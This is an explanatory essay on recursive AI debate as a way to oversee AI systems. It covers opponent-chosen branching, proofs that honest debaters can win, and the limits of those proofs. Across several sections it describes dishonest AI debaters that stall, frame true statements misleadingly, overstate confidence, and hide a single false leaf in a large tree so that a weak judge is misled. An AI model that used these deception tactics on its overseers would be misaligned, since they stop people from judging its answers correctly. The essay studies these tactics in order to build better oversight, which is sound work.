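# Opponent-chosen branching in recursive AI debate: why a false claim must contain a false subclaim, and who can find it

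## What is recursive debate, and who chooses where it goes next?

Recursive debate is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge who knows less than either of them decides who argued better, and training rewards the winner. In the recursive form, the debaters break the disputed answer into parts, and one part becomes the subject of the next round. This repeats until the disputed part is small enough for the judge to settle. In the standard design, the debater who disputes the answer chooses which part to debate next.

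*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) first proposed AI debate. People can train an AI system by showing it what to do or by grading what it did, but both methods fail once the grader cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Debate gives the grader a second, equally capable system that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are for a person to do or judge. At the easiest level, a person can do the task directly, such as labelling a picture. At the next, a person can't do the task but can recognise success, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. At the third, a person needs someone else to point out the flaws in an answer. If the alleged flaws are also hard to judge, the person needs to hear what is wrong with them, and so on. Continuing this process leads to debate, in which two systems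 keep criticising each other until the judge has enough information to decide.

In the basic game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge, either a person or a model trained to predict a person's verdicts, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Whether this works depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

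They use the board game Go to explain the idea. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, ask the first copy to respond to that, and continue until the game ends and the score is known. Whether the first move was good depends on an enormous tree of possible games. The novice sees only one of them, but that game is evidence about the tree because strong players chose every move in it.

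### Claims, subclaims and the two sides

A *claim* is a statement that one debater, the *defender*, asserts and the other, the *challenger*, can dispute. Papers often call them Alice and Bob.

To support a claim, the defender offers *subclaims*, smaller statements meant to establish it. A set of subclaims offered for one claim is a *decomposition*. Any subclaim can have subclaims of its own, so a complete argument forms a tree with the original claim at the root. A *leaf* is a subclaim that nobody breaks down further, and it goes to the judge.

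The debaters also need an *aggregation rule*, which turns answers about the subclaims into an answer about the claim. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, all parties agree on this rule before the debate begins, and a debater who offers a decomposition that fails it loses immediately. The simplest rule is that the claim is true if every subclaim is true. Another rule in the same paper, suited to an AI agent that does social science research, is that a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers in an area support it. The examples below use the simplest rule.

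An *honest* debater argues for the correct answer and makes only statements it believes. A *dishonest* one argues for a wrong answer and says whatever helps. These labels are for analysis and experiments. In the training that Irving and colleagues propose, nobody tells either system to lie, and both may defend the same answer. When they test the game, they assign one player to be honest and the other to lie. If the honest player beats every liar, that shows honesty is the best strategy, so a system trained to play well would end up honest.

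The payoffs can be simple. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training models on feedback from other models, the judge is told to pick Alice as the winner if her original answer is correct and Bob if it is not. Improving the answer later does not help Alice.

### Counting the primes up to 20

The standard worked example comes from *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI with human debaters and judges. The question is how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest defender claims nine.

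Barnes and colleagues use the disputed counts below. The undisputed counts are illustrative, chosen so that the totals add up.

In the first round, the defender splits the range in the middle and claims that there are 5 primes up to 10 and 4 primes from 11 to 20 (the supplied count), which makes 9. The second count is correct, but the first is wrong because the only primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. The challenger objects to the first count and says that there are 4 primes up to 10. The rest of the debate is only about the numbers up to 10.

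In the second round, the defender has to justify the claim that there are 5 primes up to 10. The defender splits it into two claims, that there are 3 primes up to 5 (correct, since 2, 3 and 5 are prime) and that there are 2 primes between 5 and 10. The defender also has to specify that "between 5 and 10" means the numbers above 5 up to and including 10. The challenger then objects to the second count and says there is only one.

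That leaves 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The judge checks them, finds that only 7 is prime, and gives the debate to the challenger.

Giving different counts for the two halves would not have helped the defender. If it had claimed 4 and 5 instead of 5 and 4, the surplus prime would have been in the upper half, and the challenger would have chosen that half. If the two counts had not added up to nine, the judge could have seen the error without help. The next section explains why this holds for false claims in general and what it assumes about the decomposition.

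Irving and colleagues describe the same game for a range of any size, with the debaters halving the range until a single number is left. For the numbers up to about a million, this takes twenty halvings, so the judge checks twenty small sums and whether one number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

### Why the defender does not choose the branch

If the dishonest defender could choose which subclaim the debate continues on, the defender would pick "4 primes from 11 to 20" after the first split. The judge would count 11, 13, 17 and 19, find the subclaim true, and award the debate to the defender, even though the original claim that there are nine primes up to 20 is false.

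The trick works for almost any false claim. A defender whose argument has one bad step can surround it with as many good steps as the format allows, then ask the judge to inspect a good one. The judge examines only true statements and learns only that part of the argument is true, which nobody disputed.

The judge is no better placed to choose, because a judge who could tell which half of the range contained the false count would hardly need the debate.

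If a coin flip chose the branch at each of the two splits in the small example, the debate would reach the false leaf one time in four. With twenty halvings and a single error, it would do so about one time in a million. Random choice catches arguments that have errors throughout, but a competent liar will avoid making such an argument.

The challenger is different because the game pays the challenger to find the false part. The challenger can also be as capable as the defender, since both can be copies of the same model. And the choice does a dishonest challenger little good against a true claim with a sound argument behind it: the tree has no false leaf, and wherever the challenger goes the defender can answer. (The formal version of this, the proof that the honest side can always win, needs some further conditions.)

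In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes described debate as a search through a tree. One debater has the tree in its head, and the other moves through it looking for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a leaf with no flaw, she said, you can be confident about the whole tree. A short debate is useful only because of this inference, which depends on the challenger's ability to find flaws. A leaf without a flaw is strong evidence if the challenger knew where to look, but if the challenger was guessing, the evidence is about as weak as that from the coin flips above.

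The challenger must also be held to its choice, because otherwise a dishonest challenger could reject one true statement after another and never lose. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice, the critic, says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one small inference, which the judge can follow without knowing what the terms mean. Alice cannot then object to a different line, because she claimed that the first error was here.

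### How the choice rule changed between 2018 and 2020

In the 2018 game, the debaters take turns, and each chooses the next branch by choosing which point to reply to, not in a separate step. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob may answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply takes up one point and drops the others, so nobody lists the merits of both places. A debater who changes answers loses. If Alice replied to Bali with "Hawaii", she would be admitting that Alaska was not the best answer.

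When a claim does split into pieces, the researchers let the opponent choose which piece to debate next. In the prime-counting example, Bob says which half of the range contains the lie. For a long deterministic computation, Alice reports the state at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half went wrong, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. For a judgement based on many pieces of evidence, one debater summarises the evidence and the other may challenge any aspect of the summary. The researchers are confident about this last case only if the evidence combines in a way as simple as addition.

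They also expected the rule to feel strange to human judges. In competitive debating, a team is penalized for leaving an argument unanswered, but in their game a debater needs to refute only one of the other side's arguments, because answering them all would make the debate too long. A judge who has just seen a debater's weaker point refuted may still believe the stronger, more moving one. They thought judges might need explicit instructions about this.

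Experiments in 2019 showed that a debate is hard to keep on track when debaters can reply however they like. Barnes and colleagues used tricky questions from the physics book *Thinking Physics* and wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to regain control. Debaters repeated the most persuasive part of their case, and the judge lost track of which objections still stood. The honest debater could know where the flaw was and still fail to keep the debate on it.

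So the team fixed the order of moves within a round:

1. Both debaters write an argument for their side at the same time, made of two to four claims and at most 250 characters long.
2. Each then writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. An objection can target one claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater decides, for every objection received, whether to concede it or to challenge it.
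4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. One debater defends the original claim, the other defends the objection, and whoever wins that round wins the whole game.

Each new round lowers a depth limit by one. The judge decides the last dispute when the limit reaches zero or no challenged objection remains.

Both debaters now build a case and attack the other's. The team made this change because it had noticed that a dishonest debater who set the terms of the problem could make a series of true statements inside a misleading frame, and that an honest debater who could only attack did worse against this. Debaters can therefore switch between defending and challenging from one claim to the next, and the honest debater may have to defend a claim in the next round.

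The opponent's choice survives in step 2. Nothing can become the subject of the next round unless the other side has objected to it, so a defender cannot steer the debate to a true subclaim that nobody disputes. But when several challenged objections remain, someone still has to pick among them, and here the 2019 rules do something surprising: they let the malicious debater pick. Barnes and colleagues had not settled on a proper rule and wanted a conservative test. The reasoning seems sound, provided the honest debater plays well. If the honest side objects only to false claims and challenges only bad objections, it is on the right side of every dispute in the pool, and the liar can do no worse than choose the one that will confuse the judge most. (A liar can still keep a damaging objection out of the pool by conceding it, at a price.)

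In a test, the malicious debater can choose where the debate continues because the experimenters know which debater that is. This information isn't available in training. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were describing a version in *Debate update* that doesn't need it. Both debaters propose a place to continue, and a random draw decides between the proposals. This gave the dishonest debater a new way to stall. Whenever it won the draw, it could ask the same question again and continue there, so the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand.

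Their remedy was to have both debaters say, at the end of each round, whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If one will, that debater chooses the branch, and if both will, a random draw picks which of them chooses. A debater who stalls now loses a little of their score each time. A debater who knows which subclaim is false has good reason to continue, because they should gain more in the next round than they gave up.

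## Why must a false claim contain a false subclaim?

A challenger gains from choosing the branch only if at least one branch is false. In the prime-counting debate, at least one branch was always false, however the defender divided the nine primes. The same holds for any false claim whose subclaims together imply it, because if all the subclaims were true, the claim would be true too.

### The argument and its proof

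Call the claim C and its subclaims S₁ to Sₙ. The decomposition is *valid* if C is true whenever all the subclaims are true. Recursive debate rests on this statement:

> If S₁ to Sₙ together imply C, and C is false, then at least one of S₁ to Sₙ is false.

If every subclaim were true, C would also be true, because the subclaims imply it. But C is false by assumption, so at least one subclaim must be false.

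If the defender validly breaks down the false subclaim, one of its own subclaims must be false for the same reason. So a chain of false claims runs from the original claim down to some leaf, however large the tree is.

A true claim can also have false subclaims, because people often give bad arguments for true conclusions. A challenger who finds a false subclaim has refuted the defender's argument, but not necessarily C. To be safe, the defender of a true claim needs a sound argument as well as the right answer.

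The proof also assumes that every subclaim is either true or false, but some ordinary sentences aren't clearly either. Barnes and Christiano give the example "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false when France has no king. Their 2020 rules avoid this problem by having the judge decide which of two answers to a question is better. An argument then has a flaw if the lower-level answers don't imply the answer above them, or if one of the dishonest answers is obviously worse than the honest alternative.

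### The same argument for a computation

Barnes and colleagues apply the argument to a computer that moves through a series of states. The defender claims that a computation starting in state X ends in state Z, and names a state Y for the halfway point. If the claim that X leads to Z is false, then either the claim that X leads to Y or the claim that Y leads to Z must be false.

A small made-up example shows why no choice of Y can make both halves of a false claim right. Doubling 3 four times gives 6, 12, 24 and then 48, but the defender claims the result is 50. If the defender gives the true midpoint, 12, the first half is right and the second is wrong, because doubling 12 twice gives 48. If the defender works backwards from 50 and gives 12.5, the second half is right and the first is wrong. With a midpoint of 13, both halves are wrong. If both halves were right, doubling 3 four times would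 give 50, which it doesn't.

This case is broad because checking a proof is itself a computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) considers yes-or-no questions where the right answer always has a proof that a step-by-step procedure can check. The claim that all the procedure's steps are correct is true exactly when both halves are correct, so the debaters can halve it like any other computation.

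The halving works only if the midpoint state determines everything that happens afterwards and Y means the same state in both halves. A defender can evade the second condition by describing Y vaguely.

### Rules other than "all must be true"

Many good arguments still hold without one of their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues optimistically suggest that the questions that matter might divide into those that depend very precisely on each subclaim, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. The rule "all must be true" is wrong for the second group, so the existence argument has to work for other rules too.

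*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* contains a version of the argument that works for any valid aggregation rule. The defender breaks a question into subquestions and answers each of them. Let z be the list of the defender's answers and g the list of correct answers. The rule is valid if it returns the correct answer to the main question when applied to g. The defender must also be consistent, meaning that the rule applied to z must return the defender's answer to the main question. An inconsistent defender loses at once. Let B be the set of subquestions that the defender answered wrongly, where z and g differ.

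> If the defender's answer to the main question is wrong, B is not empty.

B cannot be empty, because the rule returns the defender's wrong answer for z and the correct answer for g. If B were empty, z and g would be the same list, and the rule would return the same result for both.

The prime count is an example of this, with addition as the rule. The defender's two counts add up to nine and the correct counts add up to eight, so at least one of the defender's counts must be wrong.

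The general version is about wrong answers instead of false subclaims because a defender can also lie by denying something true. Suppose a claim is true exactly when all its subclaims are. A defender who wrongly says the claim is false has to deny at least one subclaim. Since all the subclaims are true, every denial is wrong, and the challenger can pick any of them. A defender who wrongly says the claim is true has affirmed every subclaim, and only one of those affirmations needs to be wrong. So under this rule it is much harder to hide a false "no" than a false "yes".

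Other rules force a liar to make more errors. Suppose that a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the claim is in fact false, at most 49 papers support it, so the defender has misdescribed at least 17. If the defender says that only 50 papers support it, a single misdescribed paper may be the whole lie. (Some later protocols are built around this difference.)

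The theorem depends on the rule being valid, so someone has to check that it is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires the rule to be simple, and people must be able to verify easily that correct sub-answers lead to a correct answer. The rule may reject a decomposition that is correct but hard to verify. This protects the theorem but puts honest defenders at a disadvantage when others cannot easily see that their argument is sound.

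### When every subclaim is true and the claim is false

Outside mathematics, subclaims usually support a claim without entailing it, so they can all be true while the claim is false.

The prime-counting debate came close to having a false claim with only true subclaims in its second round, when the defender had to specify that "between 5 and 10" started above 5. If that range had included 5, the defender's counts of 3 and 2 would both have been correct, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but the total would have been wrong because it counted 5 twice. Barnes and colleagues note that the challenger would then have attacked the step from the subclaims to the claim.

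The misleading frames in their physics debates were harder to expose. Each individual claim was true, so an honest challenger who had to continue on one of them could not show what was wrong.

To solve this, Barnes and Christiano added what they call the meta-debate question to every argument. It asks which side's answer the round's subquestions and their answers favour. When a dishonest argument fails to establish its conclusion, the honest debater can continue the debate on this question and explain why.

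In logical terms, the defender now asserts one more subclaim, L: "if S₁ to Sₙ are all true, then C is true." Together with L, the subclaims imply C no matter what they are about, so every decomposition becomes valid and the existence argument applies again. If C is false and S₁ to Sₙ are all true, then L is false.

The new argument also needs a link of its own, but that link is plain logic and is the same in every debate. The judge therefore has to accept it only once, which avoids an endless series of further links.

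The repair gives the challenger a subclaim to dispute, but the debaters still have to settle whether L is true. The challenger can settle it in the arithmetic example by pointing to the double-counted 5. For a physics problem, deciding whether the question has been divided up correctly may be as hard as answering it.

Irving and colleagues point out that halving a simulation works only if the simulation is deterministic. If every step involves chance, a dishonest defender can choose the random outcomes so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Suppose the defender has to report a typical run of twenty coin tosses and reports twenty heads. That run turns up about once in a million attempts, so the claim that it is typical is false, even though every subclaim ("this toss could have come up heads") is true.

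With coins, the challenger can attack the link by pointing to the total number of heads, which should be somewhere near ten. Irving and colleagues consider this kind of reply, in which the honest side finds a quantity that develops implausibly over the run, but they doubt that such a quantity always exists. They consider two other remedies:

- The question could fix the random numbers in advance, which makes the simulation deterministic again. They think that real systems probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game, especially if small changes early in the simulation have large effects later.
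- The challenger could present a second plausible run that points to a different conclusion. But a dishonest challenger could use the same move against a perfectly reasonable run.

They left the problem open.

### Subclaims that are only probable

So far every subclaim has been either true or false, but debaters will often have only degrees of belief about which. Suppose that a claim depends on ten independent subclaims, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The argument therefore has about a 40% chance of failing somewhere, yet an honest challenger has no subclaim to call false, because an objection to any one of them would be mistaken 95% of the time.

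If C can be false only when some subclaim is false, then the probability that C is false is at most the sum of the subclaims' probabilities of being false. So if C has a 40% chance of being false and rests on ten subclaims, at least one of them has at least a 4% chance of being false. With a thousand subclaims, that minimum falls to 0.04%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which both debaters know that exactly one of the defender's q answers is wrong but can only guess which. They should then give each answer a 1/q probability of being wrong. If the same thing happens in the next round, that probability falls to 1/q² for each new answer. With ten subclaims per round, debaters who are certain that the original claim is false should, after two rounds, give the statement under discussion only a 1% probability of being false.

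Honest debaters can be unsure, so a debater lies in this setting by claiming too much confidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, the debaters should state how confident they are in each point. A weak point is then open to attack only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

The existence argument also applies to these confidences. Suppose the defender of the ten-part claim says it is 95% likely when 60% would be right. If the ten subclaims are independent, the defender has to put each at about 99.5% to support the 95% figure, and at least one of those numbers must be too high. In this example all ten are, but each by only 4.5 percentage points, so a judge has to be able to tell 99.5% from 95% to notice. Irving and colleagues warned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that experiments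 would have to show whether such debates work.

Multiplying the confidences is correct only if the subclaims are independent, and often they are not. Suppose the honest debater is sure that A and B can't both be true, but doesn't know which one is false. If it puts each at 50%, multiplying gives a 25% chance that both are true, when the debater believes the chance is zero. The 2020 rules therefore have both debaters answer each question on the assumption that the defender's answers to the earlier questions are right. The honest debater then puts A at 50%, and B at 0% given that A is true, so the product is zero.

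Probabilities also cause trouble for the rule that the better answer wins. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, the honest debater correctly says that an event is 98% likely, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the event happens, as it does 98% of the time, the dishonest debater's estimate was closer and wins, so a system that learns to win as often as possible will learn to exaggerate.

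The 2020 rules use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives people their highest expected score when they state the probabilities they actually believe. Barnes and Christiano chose one that uses KL distance, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and describe it informally as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other.

In the example, the honest debater's score on each question is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the dishonest debater gave to it. When the claim is true, the honest debater loses about 0.02 points, because it gave that outcome 98% and the dishonest debater gave it 99.99%. When the claim is false, the honest debater gave that outcome 2% and the dishonest debater gave it only 0.01%, so the ratio is 200 and the honest debater gains about 5.3 points. Over a hundred such questions,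 the honest debater typically loses points on 98, gains points on two, and finishes about 8.6 points ahead. This helps only if training maximizes expected score rather than the number of wins, as it should under the rules.

A scoring rule of this kind needs a very good judge. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees of honest arguments for their physics questions. With less than half of each tree filled in, there were already around 30 nodes, and the largest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. The logarithmic rule gives the same figure. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the honest debater wins only if the judge's probability is about 99% or higher, so a judge who is 97% sure of a true statement would side with the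 dishonest debater.

### What the argument leaves open

The existence argument guarantees at least one false subclaim, but a careless liar may have errors in every branch. In a counting problem, the errors in the two halves must add up to the error in the whole, so a larger lie leaves more error for the challenger to find. Barnes and colleagues describe a dishonest debater who overstates a count and divides the excess evenly at every split. The count for each half is then only slightly too high, and after enough halvings most of the remaining intervals contain no error.

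A more careful liar can make exactly one leaf false, using a recipe from Barnes and Christiano that has the same form as the repair for misleading arguments. To argue for a false statement F, the liar picks a statement A with about a 50% chance of being true and offers two subclaims, A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second subclaim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first subclaim is false and the second counts as true, because formal logic treats a conditional as true when its condition is false.

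The liar then splits each subclaim in the same way, using new statements B and C. This gives four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there would be 1,024 leaves, and still only one would be false.

The argument doesn't identify the false subclaim either. It proves by contradiction that the subclaims can't all be true, and the proof doesn't involve checking any of them, so understanding it doesn't help a challenger find the false one.

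It may also be that nobody can tell which subclaim is false. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a dishonest defender claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this with the subclaims that it has none smaller than some number X and none larger. At least one of these subclaims must be false. But as Barnes and Christiano point out, a challenger who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number.

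## How does the opponent's choice let the honest side win?

Suppose for now that the challenger can always tell which subclaims are false. Then letting the challenger pick the branch gives the honest side a winning strategy, whether it defends a true claim or attacks a false one. Each case has a short proof by induction on the number of rounds remaining. The honest side wins when no rounds remain, and if it can win with n rounds remaining, it can also win with n + 1.

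In both proofs, the *current claim* is the claim the debate has reached. When the rounds run out, the judge decides whether it is true. If so, the defender wins; otherwise, the challenger wins.

### The honest defender wins on every branch

A tree is *sound* if every claim in it is true, each claim follows from the subclaims directly beneath it, and the judge can check every leaf.

> If the defender has a sound tree with k levels below the current claim, the defender wins whatever the challenger picks.

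If k is 0, the current claim is a true leaf, and the judge confirms it. Now suppose the statement holds for trees with k − 1 levels, and take a tree with k levels. The defender offers the subclaims at the top of the tree, which are all true. Whichever one the challenger picks, the part of the tree below it is a sound tree with k − 1 levels, so the defender wins from there.

Theorists call this property *completeness*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a version in which the honest defender wins with certainty. The proof assumes nothing about the challenger, who could be highly capable or choose at random.

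The defender doesn't know which path the challenger will take, so it must be able to produce any part of the tree on request, but it only has to produce the parts along one path. With ten subclaims per claim and ten rounds, the tree has ten billion leaves, but the defender states only 100 subclaims.

The proof never uses the condition that the subclaims imply the claim. A defender could support the true claim "there are eight primes up to 20" with "1 + 1 = 2" and win, because the judge would find that subclaim true. The condition is meant to stop a liar from doing the same with a false claim.

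### The honest challenger reaches a false leaf

> If the current claim is false and k rounds remain, a challenger who picks a false subclaim in every round wins, whatever the defender offers.

If k is 0, the judge looks at the false claim and rejects it. Now suppose the statement holds for k − 1 rounds. The defender offers subclaims for a false claim. If they don't imply the claim, the defender loses at once. If they do, at least one of them is false, by the existence argument. The challenger picks a false one, which leaves a false claim with k − 1 rounds remaining, so by assumption the challenger wins.

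This property is called *soundness*. The challenger only has to follow one chain of false claims to its end, without finding every error or following the rest of the argument.

The proof assumes that the debate ends at a claim the judge can check, but a liar has no reason to let that happen. Suppose a liar supports "there are nine primes up to 20" with two subclaims, "there are nine primes up to 20" and "2 is prime". The subclaims imply the claim, and the challenger correctly picks the false one, but that is the claim they started with. A liar who does this in every round leaves the judge with the original question. The rules can prevent this by requiring each subclaim to be smaller than the claim, for example by halving the range. They can also make the defender lose whenever the judge cannot check the last claim, but then an honest defender also loses if its sound tree has more levels than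 the debate has rounds.

Both proofs also need the judge to be right about the leaf. That one verdict decides the debate, so a mistake there reverses the result. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies what such mistakes do to training. In its model, the debaters don't know at first how the judge decides, and they have to learn the right answers from its verdicts over many debates. The paper constructs cases where the best learner makes at most m mistakes if every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to m times k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the share of mistakes eventually falls to about the share of wrong labels, but in these cases it may never do so. These are worst cases, and a typical judge's errors may do less damage.

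### Shah's version, and arguments that never end

The defender's proof assumes a sound tree. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah stated this assumption explicitly in an exchange with Abram Demski, who wrote the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. *Factored cognition* is the idea that people can solve a large problem by splitting it into small ones and combining the answers.

Shah separates two versions of the idea. In the strong version, a person can answer any question correctly, either directly or by splitting it into subquestions and combining the answers. In the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a tree of subquestions that supports it. A person can check the answer at each leaf, and can check each higher answer by assuming the answers below it are right. The person must also never accept a wrong answer when the answers below it are right.

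The weak version is only the claim that the tree exists, and in debate the debaters have to find it. So Shah says debate needs the weak version plus debaters capable enough to find the tree, while iterated amplification, a related proposal in which people do the splitting, needs the strong version.

Shah's proof is for a debate of unlimited length in which the players take turns. The honest first player states the answer and the subanswers from the top of the tree. The opponent must either concede or dispute one of the subanswers, and the first player then defends the disputed one in the same way. Each dispute moves the debate one level down the tree, which is finite, so the debate eventually reaches a leaf, where the judge confirms the first player's answer. Honesty therefore always wins for the first player, who has no reason to lie. Shah argues that similar reasoning gives an honest player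 at least an even chance of winning if the players move simultaneously.

Demski objected that some correct answers have no supporting tree. He imagined that Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates, and that no surviving evidence shows this. Shah agreed that debate would not produce the answer "fish". In his view, the honest answer would be that the evidence doesn't settle the question, and anyone who disputed this would have to give a better answer and would fail. Under this view, the hypothesis counts an answer as "correct" only if the available evidence can support it.

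Demski also doubted that the opponent would go down the honest player's tree at all. In his example, the first player breaks 2 + 2 = 4 into simple sums. The second player ignores them and says that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 3 is one more than 2. The first player asks which of its steps is wrong. The second player replies that it doesn't know, that the tree may be huge, and that its own argument shows there must be an error somewhere.

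If the debate moves to the second player's argument, it may never end, because the second player can support "2 + 3 is 6" with "2 + 4 is 7", support that with "2 + 5 is 8", and so on. Each step is valid. Each level contains a false subclaim, as the existence argument requires, but the tree has no leaves, so there is no false leaf to find. The honest player can ask how deep the tree goes, but if the debate will stop at some unknown point, the second player can name a depth that nobody will reach.

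Demski accepted Shah's proof on the condition that the debate must continue on the first player's claims. Another reply in the discussion used a depth limit to deal with endless trees. An answer whose tree fits within the limit beats one whose tree is deeper, so an endless tree wins only when no honest answer has a tree that fits. Shah had already noted that relying on a depth limit weakens the result for real debates, because presumably not every question has a tree within a fixed depth.

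Demski also worried that even a good argument might always have a misleading reply that convinces the judge. The losing side could then keep replying, and whoever spoke last would win. He had proposed a scoring rule that makes conceding worthwhile. Shah answered that if every honest argument has a convincing dishonest reply, the players cannot tell honesty from dishonesty by playing, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome. If the misleading replies run out before the debate does, the honest player gets the last word, and ordinary scoring is enough.

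Demski came to agree and added a note to his essay saying so. Shah conceded that Demski's starting assumption, that every bad argument has a refutation people can follow, did not seem to imply weak factored cognition. Demski still preferred to assume something weaker than Shah did, namely that misleading replies always exist but are harder to find than honest ones. An argument from that assumption has to be about what happens during training, because perfect players would find the misleading replies too.

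### The opponent's choice as "for every"

Saying that all the subclaims are true means that subclaim i is true for every number i. A judge without time to check them all can let an opponent choose i. If an opponent who knows the subclaims cannot find a false one, they are all true.

A full debate tests a longer statement of the same kind: there is a set of subclaims such that, for every pick, there is a further set such that, for every pick, and so on, the judge accepts the claim that remains. The defender chooses the set at each "there is", and the challenger makes the pick at each "for every".

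Irving and colleagues used this to measure how much debate can help a weak judge. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then asked which questions the judge could settle as the debate got longer, if both debaters played perfectly.

| Moves in the debate | What has to hold for the answer "yes" | Class of problems |
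|---|---|---|
| None | The judge says yes unaided | P |
| Alice speaks | There is a statement that makes the judge say yes | NP |
| Alice speaks, Bob replies | There is a statement such that, for every reply, the judge says yes | Σ₂P |
| A number of moves that grows polynomially with the question | "There is" and "for every" alternate throughout the debate | PSPACE |

*PSPACE* is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. It includes P and NP, and theorists widely believe it is much larger than either. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom perfect play gives the right answer. Their proof uses the textbook result that every such problem can be written as an alternating statement of the kind in the table's last row.

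Halving a computation shows why this works. A computer with 100 bits of memory has at most 2^100 possible states, so any computation that finishes does so within 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. Nobody could check that many steps. But Alice can write down any one state in 100 bits, and after 100 halvings the dispute is about a single step. Each message is short because the computation uses little memory, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

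The theorem also marks the limit of what this kind of debate can do. Barnes and colleagues point out that a computer can work out who wins any such game by backtracking through the possible debates, using only roughly the memory needed to hold one transcript.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The prime count shows why. The best method they cite for counting the primes up to N takes roughly √N steps, or about 10^50 steps when N is 10^100. A debate about that count would need only about 330 halvings, but Alice has to know the count before the debate starts, and the theorem assumes that she does. Lechner and colleagues point out more generally that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. They think AI systems are unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone those of PSPACE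 problems, and that an AI system's advantage over people may lie more in what it has learned about the world than in computing power.

Demski raised a different objection, about the judge. To settle PSPACE problems, the judge has to accept claims about enormous computations until someone disputes them, assuming that at least one debater is honest. He argued that if the judge instead weighs each claim on its merits, the most that debate clearly reaches is NP, where a short argument is enough to show that an answer is right.

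### Older games with the same rule

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* traces the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time checker back to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's 1981 work on alternating Turing machines. An ordinary nondeterministic machine accepts if any one of its possible paths succeeds. An alternating machine also has branching points where every path must succeed. The problems that such a machine can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. In debate, the defender chooses the path at the "any" points and the challenger chooses it at the "every" points.

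Logicians used the rule even earlier. From the late 1950s, Paul Lorenzen described logic as a dialogue between a proponent, who asserts a statement, and an opponent, who attacks it. If the proponent asserts "A and B", the opponent picks which half the proponent must defend, but if the proponent asserts "A or B", the proponent picks. Jaakko Hintikka later built a theory of meaning on a similar game, in which the players work down to a statement with no parts, and whether that statement is true determines who wins. In this theory, a sentence is true if the player defending it has a winning strategy.

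Hintikka's game is closer to debate, where a judge decides what the facts decide in his game. But in his game the sentence determines its parts, since "A and B" can only split into A and B. In debate the defender invents the parts, so someone has to check that together they imply the original claim.

### The cost of one wrong pick

The proof that an honest challenger can win requires the challenger to dispute a false subclaim in every round, and one mistake breaks it. If the challenger in the prime-counting debate disputes the correct count for the upper half, the liar has a true claim to defend. The proof that an honest defender can win then applies to the liar, who can win with just a sound argument for that claim.

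A challenger who picks correctly 90% of the time in each round has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of getting through ten rounds without a mistake. Over twenty rounds this falls to 12%. To have a 90% chance of getting through ten rounds, the challenger must pick correctly about 99% of the time in each.

This calculation doesn't require mistakes in different rounds to be independent. The soundness proof in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has the same form: if the chance of a right pick is at least p in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, the chance of reaching a false leaf after d rounds is at least p^d.

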